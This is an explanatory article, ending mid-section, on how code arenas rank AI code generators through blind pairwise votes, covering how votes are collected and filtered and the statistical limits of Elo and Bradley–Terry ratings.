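# Ranking AI code generators by blind pairwise votes: Elo ratings and their statistical limits with few raters

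## Background: blind votes, ratings and why code is ranked this way

A code generator is an AI model that writes programs from a request in ordinary language, whether for a function that sorts a list of dates, the next few lines of a file, or a whole web application. One common way to rank these models is to have people compare them blind. Each person sees two unnamed models' responses to the same request and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns many votes into a numerical rating for each model, which determines its rank. Platforms and studies that use this method are called arenas. People usually call the ratings "Elo ratings", after a chess rating system, even when they are calculated differently.

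The older way to rank code generators is to test their code. OpenAI's HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from 2021, has 164 short Python problems. A model writes a function, a script runs it on prepared inputs, and the answer counts only if it passes every check. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and anyone can rerun the tests later on the same code and get the same result. For a function with one right answer, this is plainly better than a vote, because a person glancing at two sorting routines will miss bugs that ten lines of test code would catch.

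But much of what people ask for has no single right answer. Arena, the company behind the best-known leaderboards of this kind, examined more than 250,000 requests that users typed into its coding site over five months. About 29% were for something modelled on a known product or website, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. One user asked for a chess game with legal-move highlighting, checkmate detection and an optional computer opponent. A tester could script a good part of that, for example by entering an illegal move to see whether the program refuses it, but it is much harder to script a test of whether the board is pleasant to play on. Another user asked for little more than an animation about padel, a racket sport, for the main page of a website. Thousands of different pages would satisfy that request, and some would be far better than others.

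Someone also has to write the tests, and open-ended requests like these each need new ones. An arena doesn't need tests, because the person who typed the request can judge the result against what they had in mind. Professional programmers also care whether colleagues can read and change the code later, and a function can pass every test and still be 300 lines of tangled code. Raters can mark that down, but only if the arena shows them the code and they read it.

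### One request, two apps, one vote

Suppose someone asks for a page that tracks cryptocurrency prices, with a pie chart of their holdings. The site sends the request to two models and shows the finished apps side by side, labeled A and B. App A has every feature, but its charts don't all fit on the screen. App B looks tidy, but its pie chart doesn't update when the holdings change. The person tries both for a minute and votes for B. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

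This is a blind pairwise comparison, in which a person, called the rater, sees two unnamed outputs for the same request and votes for the better one. Hiding the names matters because many people already have a favourite company. The vote records only that B beat A once. It doesn't include the reason, and a slight preference counts exactly as much as an overwhelming one. A second rater who tested the pie chart might well have picked A, and it's not obvious that either rater would have been wrong.

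Real pairs can be much more alike than this. *WebDev Arena*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces a screenshot from an early code arena. It shows two models' versions of the same small tool, a parser for HTML headers, with the same input fields. A vote between two such apps may depend on a detail.

Raters can also decline to pick a winner. According to *WebDev Arena*, LMArena's own account of that site (the company was renamed Arena in January 2026), 36.6% of votes were for model A, 37% for model B, 7.8% for a tie, and 18% for "both bad". About 74% of votes therefore named a winner, compared with 68% in the company's arena for ordinary conversation. To explain the "both bad" votes, LMArena looked at apps that had failed outright, for instance because a model had relied on a software library that does not exist. The site shows raters apps with errors just as it shows them working ones,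 according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. Votes therefore pick up some of what a test would catch, at least when the fault is visible on the screen.

Ratings summarize the votes. They are based on the assumption that each model has a strength, and that the difference between two models' strengths determines how often one should beat the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point difference in ratings means the higher-rated model has 10 to 1 odds of winning, and equal ratings mean either model is equally likely to win. Two models that never met can still get ratings that can be compared, through the opponents they share.

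Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, and another month's votes would have given a somewhat different rating. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the same study were repeated many times, a stated share of these ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) for 9 January, the top model, from Anthropic, had a rating of 1511, plus or minus 10, from 5,730 votes. The second, from OpenAI, had 1481, plus or minus 17, from only 1,647 votes. The leaderboard also gave a range of plausible ranks, which for the OpenAI model was second to fifth.

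The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes. If the raters as a group are biased toward flashy pages, collecting ten times as many votes will narrow the interval but won't remove that bias from the rating.

### From chess tournaments to code

The statistics behind these rankings date from 1929, when the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied how to rank players in chess tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player a strength, such that a player's chance of winning a game equals their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model, now called the Bradley-Terry model, in 1952. Its uses included taste tests of food, where people can usually say which of two dishes they prefer even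 when they would struggle to score either one out of ten.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Milwaukee and a strong tournament player, had a more practical aim. Chess federations wanted a number for each player that a clerk could update after every event. In Elo's system the winner takes points from the loser: a few for an expected win, many for a surprise. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the international federation followed in 1970. (Elo is a surname, though many leaderboards print it in capitals as if it were an acronym.)

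Chatbot Arena brought Elo's rating system to AI models in May 2023. According to Arena, the site began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. It belonged to a research collective named LMSYS. Visitors typed any question, read two anonymous answers and voted. At first the site updated its ratings after each vote, as Elo had done after each game. In December 2023 it switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Recent games should count more in chess because players improve or decline over the years, but a released model mostly stays the same, so the order in which votes arrive should make no difference. People still use the name "Elo" for scores that are no longer computed by his method.

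LMSYS gave Chatbot Arena its own website in September 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*), and arenas just for code followed within months. Willison dates the announcement of Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, to 12 November 2024. A programmer in the middle of a task asks it for help with a stretch of code and chooses between two suggestions without learning which models wrote them (Carnegie Mellon University, *Copilot Arena helps rank real world LLM coding abilities*). WebDev Arena, which came in December 2024, has raters judge running web apps. Willison remarked at the time that "web development" there meant specifically React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

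By late 2025 models no longer answered such requests in a single response. They created files, ran the code and fixed it. On 12 November 2025 LMArena announced a successor for this kind of work, Code Arena, and moved its web-development ranking there the same day. Arena has repeatedly split the ranking since then. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records separate lists for single-document pages and multi-file applications in February 2026, a list for apps that models build from an image in April, and a list for full-stack apps (the server side as well as the visible page) in July.

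### The code leaderboard in late 2026

Arena counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

Its code leaderboard accounts for a small part of that total but is large by the standards of this method. On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) reported 391,241 votes on 90 models for web development, up from 95,449 votes on 34 models in January. Since each vote involves two models, the June total is an average of roughly 8,700 votes per model. The board has grown since then, with one Alibaba model that joined at the start of September receiving 25,449 votes by late November.

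The Chinese news site 凤凰网 printed the front-end list for the week of 16 to 22 November in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up of Arena's rankings. The top seven places are listed below. The words in brackets are settings for how much computation a model spends on its answer.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1824 | ±16 | 2,042 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1819 | ±11 | 4,952 |
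| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | 1772 | ±9 | 6,785 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1769 | ±15 | 2,093 |
| 5 | GPT 6.2 Astra (Max) | 1766 | ±15 | 1,913 |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1765 | ±14 | 2,305 |
| 7 | GPT 6 Astra (Max) | 1764 | ±8 | 9,391 |

Five points separate first place from second. If the ratings were exactly right, the leader would win about 51 of every 100 votes between the two, a difference no user could notice. The intervals are also wide enough that the true order may well be the reverse. The gap between second and third is better supported, because it is 47 points, or about 57 votes in 100, and the two intervals do not overlap. Places three to seven are nearly tied, but they still have to be listed in some order, and a reader who sees only the ranks will think the third model is clearly better than the seventh.

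Ratings are also meaningful only within their own list. Gemini 4 Carbon, at the same setting, had 1769 points and fourth place here, but 1527 points and first place on Arena's general leaderboard that week. The 242-point difference does not measure a difference in ability, because each rating places the model relative to the others on the same list, based on that list's requests and raters.

### Elo ratings without votes

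Some ratings for code look just like these but aren't based on votes. CodeElo, which Shanghaoran Quan and colleagues at Alibaba published in January 2025, submits a model's programs to Codeforces, a programming contest website that checks them with hidden tests. It then places the model among the people who entered the same contest and calculates the rating a human would get for that result. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 1578. On Arena's board of June 2026, a model named GLM-5.2 had 1593. These figures are unrelated. The first comes from solving set problems with checkable answers and the second from people's preferences between web pages, so a model could rate very highly on one scale and be mediocre on the other.

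Not every list on Arena's own site depends on votes in this way. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens during a working session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again.

People use a table like the one above to find the model that writes better code, but it shows how often a particular crowd, with its own requests, preferred one finished page to another. Those preferences may be a good guide, but raters reward what they notice, and a model's score depends partly on the requests it was given and the models it was compared with. Chance also affects the score, and a few dozen votes are too few to reduce its effect as thousands can. A software firm that asks six of its senior engineers to compare models blind will collect a few dozen votes, or at best a few hundred, although its engineers may well spot faults that a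 passing visitor would miss. In both cases, the question is when a higher rating means a better code generator.

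## How a code arena collects a vote

To collect a vote, a code arena chooses two models, sends them the request and, in most cases, runs the code they write. The operators discard some votes before calculating ratings. Any of these steps can affect which model ranks higher, and votes are lost at several of them.

Four arenas have collected votes on generated code in quite different ways. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the comparison inside the code editor, where a vote takes one keystroke. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people run and test programs in ten languages, including Python, Java and Rust. The other two are WebDev Arena and its successor, Code Arena.

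| Arena | First votes | What the rater compares | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | October 2024 | Two completions in the rater's own file | 11,604 votes on 10 models |
| WebDev Arena | December 2024 | Two single-file web apps | Over 80,000 votes |
| BigCodeArena | February 2025 | Two programs and their output | 14,123 conversations with 10 models; 4,731 votes kept |
| Code Arena | November 2025 | Two web projects, each built over several steps | 391,241 votes on 90 models by June 2026 |

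### What reaches the models

Half of the requests on WebDev Arena had 11 tokens or fewer, a token being a word or part of one. LMArena put much longer instructions before each request. It told the model to act as an expert front-end engineer, put everything in one file and use particular tools for layout and color, and it promised a $1 million tip for good work. Models also had to return their code in a fixed format, with separate fields for items such as the program and the libraries it needed. If a model couldn't produce that format, a small OpenAI model converted its code, according to Epoch AI.

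LMArena entered four models twice, once with the format and once without, and all four rated higher without it. The difference was 13 points for OpenAI's o1 and 89 points for a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. LMArena called all four differences statistically significant, but the one for o1 is smaller than the combined uncertainty of its two ratings, so it may well be chance. The Gemini difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though the version without the format had only 405 votes. Someone who used that Gemini model outside the arena could have found it a good deal better than its official rating suggested.

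Completions in Copilot Arena often had to fit the code after them as well as the code before them, because programmers often want new lines in the middle of a file. Chat models did this badly, mostly because they repeated existing code or got the formatting wrong. Chi and colleagues told each model to begin and end by copying some of the surrounding code, which their software then cut out. On a test set of 1,640 gaps in finished programs, this raised the success rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 7% to 49%, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56% to 73%. Without the fix, many votes would have measured little more than formatting, but the ranking now applies to each model combined with a workaround that other editors may not use.

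The site also chooses which two models compete. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model usually has the same chance of entering a battle, but new and leading ones may come up more often. Companies can enter unreleased models under code names, but every pair must include at least one model that the public can already use. Copilot Arena favoured pairs that respond quickly, because programmers won't wait long for a completion.

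Copilot Arena doesn't run the code, so its raters judge by reading. The other three run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a faulty program can do no damage. BigCodeArena has eight such environments, including several for web frameworks, one for games and one for diagrams. Zhuo and colleagues argue that raters need to see code run because people often misjudge whether it is correct when they only read it. Their example is a request for a photo gallery that adapts to the size of the screen. Both models' code looked reasonable, but when it ran, only one gallery worked well.

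### What raters see and do

Copilot Arena's raters were 1,642 users of its free editor extension, who were unpaid but got free access to good models. When a user paused, two suggestions appeared in grey, one above the other. Pressing tab accepted the upper one and shift+tab the lower one, and the chosen code went straight into the file. These raters knew what the code was for and had to work with what they picked, an advantage that none of the other three designs has to the same degree.

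Most suggestions, however, never lead to a vote. Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million in three months, or roughly 390 for every vote. Users could ignore both suggestions and keep typing, and there was no button for a tie or for "both bad". Someone who kept typing may have disliked both suggestions, or may have known what to write and never looked. Chi and colleagues also found that the longer a pair took to appear, the less likely users were to accept either suggestion. Votes on slow models therefore come disproportionately from moments when a programmer was willing to wait.

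Position also had a large effect. In *Copilot Arena*, an early LMArena report from 2024, 82% of the completions that users accepted were the upper one. Habit probably explains much of this, because Tab accepted the upper completion and is also the key that accepts suggestions in ordinary completion tools. Copilot Arena put the two models in random order, which keeps either from gaining by its position, but a vote cast out of habit still doesn't show which completion the user preferred. Suppose some users always take the upper completion and the rest ignore position. To reach 82%, the first group would have to cast 64% of the votes. A model that the second group prefers 60% of the time would then win only about 54% of all votes, and the ratings would make the models look more alike than they are.

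The true share of careless votes may be smaller. The median vote in Chi and colleagues' study came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, and they took this as a sign that users considered both. But 7 seconds is enough time either to read two short completions or to read only one and press tab.

Any visitor to WebDev Arena could vote. Many had no particular app in mind and clicked one of the sample requests on the main screen. The most common request, for a clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor, came up 4,189 times, followed by a clone of WhatsApp (3,385) and a game of chess (3,154). A person who asks for a WhatsApp clone out of curiosity will look at it for a while, but probably won't find out whether it loses messages.

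BigCodeArena lets raters use the running program, edit its code and run it again. They have the same four voting options as on WebDev Arena, and can also judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability, interface design and how well the model explained its code. The conversations came from more than 500 IP addresses. Because it takes time to gather volunteers on the open web, Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 experts, gave them detailed guidelines and asked them to vary their requests.

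Only a third of those conversations ended up in the ranking. Zhuo and colleagues dropped any conversation that had fewer than two turns or in which no code had run. This reasonably removes people who typed one line and left. But the 15 experts were told to hold at least two exchanges and ordinary visitors weren't, so the 4,731 remaining votes probably lean toward the experts. The filter also removed conversations that ended after one request because the first program was perfect.

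Code Arena gives each model tools to create, read and edit files and to run commands, and raters can watch the app take shape. They can also open the files and send follow-up requests. In July 2026, Arena launched a full-stack version that added databases and user logins. Arena (2026) explains on its help page that the voting buttons appear only after the rater has previewed both results. Raters can still vote without testing either app thoroughly or opening the code.

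When Arena opened Code Arena, it did not carry over any votes from WebDev Arena, on the grounds that the two used different environments and scoring. That was surely right, because a model that can fix its own errors before anyone sees them is doing a different task from a model that gets one attempt.

### How raters can guess the model

After a vote reveals the two models' names, Arena's Battle Mode draws a new pair for the next request, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The rater therefore can't use what they just learned to recognise the next answer. Arena also lets people choose two named models to compare, but it leaves those votes out of the public rankings.

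The simplest way around the blinding is to ask a model its name. Arena uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried this, and removes them. Arena reported in July 2025 that they account for less than 4% of votes. The method looks for users' attempts to get a name, so it could miss a name that a model gives unprompted, for example in a comment at the top of its code.

Speed can also reveal a model's identity, since regular users know which models are slow. Even when it doesn't, raters may prefer the answer that arrives first. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena wait until the slower model has finished and show the two results together. This seems to have worked in Copilot Arena, where the top two models in the 2024 ranking were also the two slowest, with typical waits of over 2 seconds, and the fastest model came second to last. Code Arena can't hide speed this way if raters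 watch both apps being built. Arena stores the response time with each vote, so it can at least check whether faster models get more votes because of their speed.

An arena may not need to hide speed. The coding agent Devin has its own arena, where the answer the user picks becomes the basis for the next step of the work. Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* comes with a note that, unlike other leaderboards, it doesn't penalize models for being fast. For someone choosing a tool to work with all day, a good answer in 5 seconds may be more useful than a slightly better one in 60. But a ranking based on such votes can't show which model writes better code, because a vote doesn't record how much speed influenced it.

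Style is the hardest clue to a model's identity to remove. Someone who builds web pages with the same model every day may recognise its favourite layouts and colours, and an arena can't remove those without changing the pages it wants people to judge. The best evidence that something like this affects votes comes from Arena's chat rankings. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into blind battles partway through. A model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Users may have recognised a familiar style, or the new answer may have fitted better with what came before. Arena also found a bias toward the answer on the left. It now estimates both effects when it fits the ratings and subtracts them, but only for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

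### Which votes the operators discard

Popular requests are the main target for filtering. If thousands of people click on the same chess example, the ranking partly measures how well models build chess games. LMArena removed duplicates from 103,096 WebDev Arena votes, which left 61,473. The order of the models hardly changed, though the top model's lead over second place fell from 117 points to 102.

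Arena has since made this routine, with a less strict rule. It counts how often each request appears and limits the number of votes it keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes. Only requests with identical text are counted together, so "make a chess game" and "build me a chess game" presumably count as different requests.

In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people whose voting looks statistically abnormal, to remove votes unrelated to the quality of the answers. A month later it began removing the rare battles between a model and itself, which could happen when the site reached the same model through two connections. In the converted chats, Arena doesn't use battles that the user skipped.

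Arena can also drop votes on a single model based on when they were cast. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's score in Code Arena and three other rankings using only votes from 1 July onward, although the model had been on the leaderboards since 10 June.

Filtering has little effect on the rankings when there are many votes. When Arena overhauled its filters in January 2026 and applied them more consistently, the rankings barely moved, but it warned that scores could shift more for models and leaderboards with fewer votes. Arena also waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. A company that asks its own engineers to vote might collect only 200, and dropping 20 of them, even for a good reason, could change the order of its models.

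Outsiders need the data to check these decisions. Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of its votes. Copilot Arena has the most realistic working conditions but is the hardest for outsiders to examine. Its raters were often working on private code, so Chi and colleagues released only a small set of examples that they had checked by hand. Zhuo and colleagues counted 114 public examples from Copilot Arena, compared with about 10,500 from WebDev Arena.

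### When each vote needs an agent session

A code completion takes a second or two to generate and a few more to judge. The work of an agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools, takes far longer to generate and judge. Arena (2026) found that sessions in its Agent Mode averaged about 16.5 tool calls, such as running a command or writing a file, in one week of 2026. By the end of about a third of recent sessions, the model was reading at least 128,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of a novel.

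Each blind comparison needs two runs, which cost money. On 13 August 2026, the top-ranked agent, Claude Opus 5 on its High setting, cost an average of $1.78 per task (Arena, 2026). If both runs cost that much, 1,000 votes would cost about $3,600 in computation. If a rater spends 20 minutes testing each pair, those votes would also take more than 330 hours of raters' time.

Some of what matters in a large app doesn't show up in 20 minutes. Arena suggests using its full-stack version to build, for example, a learning app that people return to over days or weeks. A rater who votes on the first day can't know whether the app will still have their progress a week later.

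SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena* runs blind battles between coding agents and shows raters the changes each agent made to a set of files. It ends any session that lasts more than 10 minutes, which keeps costs down but rules out the long jobs people increasingly use agents for. Raters can also send separate follow-up messages to the two agents. If the messages differ, the agents are no longer doing quite the same task, and the vote is harder to interpret.

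Since July 2026, Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which estimate a new model's rating before people have voted on it. The estimates come from models trained on millions of past votes, so their accuracy depends on raters judging new models the way they judged old ones.

For agents, Arena gave up pairwise votes. The scores on its Agent Arena leaderboard are neither Elo nor Bradley–Terry ratings. Each session runs one agent, whose main model the site picks at random, and Arena measures what happens. The first version, in June 2026, used five signals:

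- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered after a command failed
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average over all the models. If *Y* is the result of a session and there are *K* models, the score of model *m* is

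$$\text{net improvement}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[Y \mid k]$$

If users approved 60% of one model's tasks and the average across models was 50%, the model would score +10 percentage points on that signal. The overall score averages the signals and gives more weight to recent sessions. Random assignment, rather than the pairing used in a vote, keeps the comparison fair, because a model gets easier tasks or more lenient users only by luck, and luck averages out over many sessions. On 13 August, after nearly 1.8 million sessions with 49 models, Claude Opus 5 led with +12.19%.

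This takes much less work per observation, since each session needs only one run and nobody has to compare anything. But Arena now has to define success, and some of its definitions were poor. Until October 2026 the score for handling failed commands measured only how quickly an agent recovered, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit for it. Arena replaced this with a measure of failures per command, and many models' positions changed. Two weeks earlier, it had fixed a similar flaw in the score for following corrections.

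Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records that Arena revised the leaderboard again on 18 November. Arena dropped the signal for nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely make that error. It also tied the scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a model's score no longer falls just because better ones join.

Raters have no official definition of success, and each applies their own. Judging by votes is still the most practical option for some kinds of work. Six days after revising its agent scores, Arena opened a leaderboard for 3D games, worlds and simulations, which ranks models by blind votes from Code Arena.

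## From votes to ratings: the Elo update and the Bradley–Terry fit

After an arena has collected its votes and discarded some of them, it has a list of results, such as A beat B, or B and D tied. Elo's method processes this list one vote at a time, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. A rating means the same thing under both methods, but they can rank the models differently from the same votes.

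### What a rating gap means

If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The formula gives an expected score rather than a probability of winning because a drawn chess game counts as half a point. If every vote names a winner, the two are equal. The expected score depends only on the gap between the ratings, so it is the same for 1500 against 1400 as for 1100 against 1000.

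| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |

When two models' ratings are close, each point of difference adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the higher-rated model's chance of winning. A model's preference margin is the distance between its share of the decisive votes and one half. A 20-point lead, which can separate several places on a crowded leaderboard, corresponds to a margin of only 2.9 percentage points.

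A vote records which output the rater preferred but not by how much, so a large rating gap doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. Suppose one model's web pages are nearly always slightly nicer than a rival's, and it wins 90% of the votes. Its rating would be about 380 points higher than the rival's. Suppose a second model builds far better programs than the same rival on a third of requests and is indistinguishable from it on the rest, so it wins two votes in three. Its lead would be only 120 points, although many users would find it more useful than the first model.

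### Updating after each vote

After each match, Elo's method compares A's actual score $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie) with the expected score and moves A's rating by a share of the difference:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The K-factor $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. With $K = 32$, the winner of a match between two equally rated models gains 16 points. A model rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

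The final Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 with K = 32, and they split ten matches 5–5. If A wins the first five, it gains 16, 14.5, 13.2, 12.1 and 11 points, with each gain smaller because A's expected chance of winning has risen. A is then at 1567 and B at 1433. When A loses the next five, it loses 21.9, 20.1, 18.3, 16.6 and 15.1 points, so A ends at 1475 and B at 1525. If A instead loses the first five and wins the last five, A ends 50 points ahead. In both cases the final ratings give the leader a 57% chance of winning the next match, although each model has won exactly half.

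A smaller K reduces this effect. With K = 4, the same ten votes leave A only about 1 point ahead or behind. But a model that won all ten matches would then gain less than 20 points, so a strong newcomer would take a long time to reach its proper place.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because the latest votes keep moving the ratings. If two equally good models were compared repeatedly with K = 32, the gap between their ratings would fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points, whether after 500 votes or 500,000. The standard deviation is roughly √(174K), so with K = 4 it would still be about 26 points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such a score "never converges", which they call both a benefit and a drawback.

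The best-known experiments on this date from when many AI leaderboards still used Elo's update. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models, with the better one winning 51%, 55% or 60% of the time. They shuffled the same results into different orders and recalculated the ratings, using values of K from 1 to 64. At 60% the ratings were fairly stable. Near 50% a single ordering often put the wrong model on top, and a high K made this worse. They recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orderings, beyond which the averages hardly changed.

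Averaging removes most of the effect of order but not the effect of K. In another of their simulations, A had a 51% chance of beating B, B had a 75% chance of beating C, and A never met C. With K = 1, the average over 100 orderings still put B 20 points above A, because B had gained points by beating C and A's rating had risen too slowly to catch up. With K = 16, the average put the three models in the right order. Someone ranking real models doesn't know the right order in advance, so they can't use it to choose K.

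One programmer's public arena uses online Elo with very little data, just 211 votes on 37 models. Whenever the programmer saved a code change, a script displayed two models' one-line descriptions of it, and the programmer picked the better one. All models started at 1200, with K = 32, and their ratings run from 1074 to 1326.

The script paired models with similar ratings, so nearly every vote moved both models by about 16 points. As a result, every rating in the table is within 6 points of 1200 + 16 × (wins − losses). A model that won 5 of 6 matches and one that won 7 of 10 both have 1264. A model with two wins and one loss has 1216, the same as two models with eight wins and seven losses, even though each of those two played five times as many matches.

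The leader of that table won all 8 of its matches and is 30 points ahead of the runner-up, which won 11 of 16. If the leader had lost one match, it would have about 32 fewer points, roughly the size of its lead. The runner-up's record isn't strong evidence either, because a model no better than its opponents would win at least 11 of 16 about one time in ten. With 37 models, a few such records should turn up by luck. The programmer lists each model's number of matches, which readers need at least as much as the ratings.

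### Fitting all the votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model $i$ a single strength $\theta_i$. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

This is Elo's formula with a different unit. To find the strengths, one asks how probable the actual votes would be under any given set of them. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, that probability, the likelihood, is

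$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{\,w_{ji}}$$

The fit chooses the strengths that make $L$ as large as possible. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the votes are independent. The formula contains only counts of wins, so the order of the votes can't affect the result, and there is no K to choose. For the ten matches that A and B split, the likelihood is $p^5(1-p)^5$. It is largest at $p = ½$, so the fitted gap is zero whichever model won first.

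At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. The fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C, and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

Now suppose A and C do meet, and split 100 votes evenly. A then has 110 wins in 200 matches, and the fitted ratings must predict that total. The fit puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C, which predicts 53 wins for A against B and 57 against C. These add up to 110, but A actually won 60 and 50. A single rating per model is a compromise between its results against different opponents, so someone choosing between just A and B would do better to look at their direct matches.

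Elo's update turns out to be a crude way of doing this same fit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, show that each Elo update is one step uphill on the likelihood, using a single vote. A proper fit takes its steps using all the votes and stops when no further step helps, whereas Elo's method uses each vote once and moves on. They also restate a theorem from Zermelo's 1929 work: with enough votes, once one model's rating is fixed, the likelihood has at most one peak. Two people who fit the same votes should therefore get the same gaps, wherever their software starts. (Their own method adds a term for each rater's reliability.)

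In practice most people use logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Clayton gives an example in a blog post, with four competitors and two matches, the first between a and b and the second between c and d:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

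The regression's weights are the strengths. With only these two matches, the regression couldn't compare a with c, because no result connects the two pairs. An analyst can also add columns for other things that affect votes, such as which answer was on the left or how the answers were styled. Arena's *FAQ* lists this flexibility among the reasons for using Bradley–Terry.

The strengths come out in units of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. To put them on the scale familiar from chess, one multiplies and adds a constant:

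$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i \approx 1000 + 173.7\,\theta_i$$

One unit of natural log-odds is thus about 174 rating points. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, which is right if the strengths use base-10 logarithms. The usual code produces base-10 strengths by putting ln 10 and −ln 10 in each row of the design matrix instead of 1 and −1. Multiplying natural log-odds by 400 makes every gap 2.3 times too large, so a lead of 20 points looks like 46.

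The constant is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. The fit still needs a fixed point, or it would have infinitely many equally good solutions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual choices: fix one model's strength, or make all the strengths average zero. Some leaderboards have anchored their ratings to an old model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1000. The ranking is the same either way. But if the average is fixed, each strong new model lowers the others' ratings, even though none of them has got worse. With a single anchor, each model's confidence interval describes its gap to the anchor, so an anchor with few votes makes every interval wide.

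A plain Bradley–Terry fit cannot give a finite rating to a model that has won or lost every vote. The undefeated leader of the programmer's arena would get an infinite rating, because a higher strength always makes its eight straight wins more probable. Elo's method gave it 1325.5, which looks more reasonable but is just the starting rating plus nearly 16 points for each win. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for large strengths, which keeps such ratings finite and ensures a unique solution when there are few votes. The analyst must choose the size of the penalty, much as with K in Elo, and that choice partly determines the leader's rating.

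### What changed when arenas switched

In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced Chatbot Arena's switch to Bradley–Terry, the team says its Elo ratings had varied considerably. It had tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable while still letting new models climb quickly, and settled on averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, much as Boubdir and colleagues recommend. The average ratings were fine, and the Bradley–Terry fit later produced nearly the same ranking.

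The confidence intervals were the bigger problem. LMSYS had calculated them from the spread of those 1,000 results, which includes variation added by Elo's update, so they were too wide. After the switch it used the bootstrap, which draws a random sample of the votes with replacement, as large as the original set, refits the ratings, and repeats the process many times. Models with few votes now had visibly wider intervals than the rest, as they should. The data-labelling company Scale AI describes the same procedure for its own leaderboards, with 1,000 rounds as an example. LMArena has since replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives the intervals directly, in a free software package called Arena-Rank. The package also reweights the votes so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly.

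*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on two sets of votes. Glicko is based on Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, tending to move towards winners. The first set had 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena on 57 models, some of which had over 30,000 matches and some under 1,000. The second came from a controlled study and had 2,858 votes on 11 models, each with between 501 and 529 matches.

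They first checked whether the final ranking kept the order when voters preferred one model to a second and the second to a third. The prediction scores in the right-hand columns measure how closely each method forecast the number of wins in votes it hadn't seen, where 1 is perfect.

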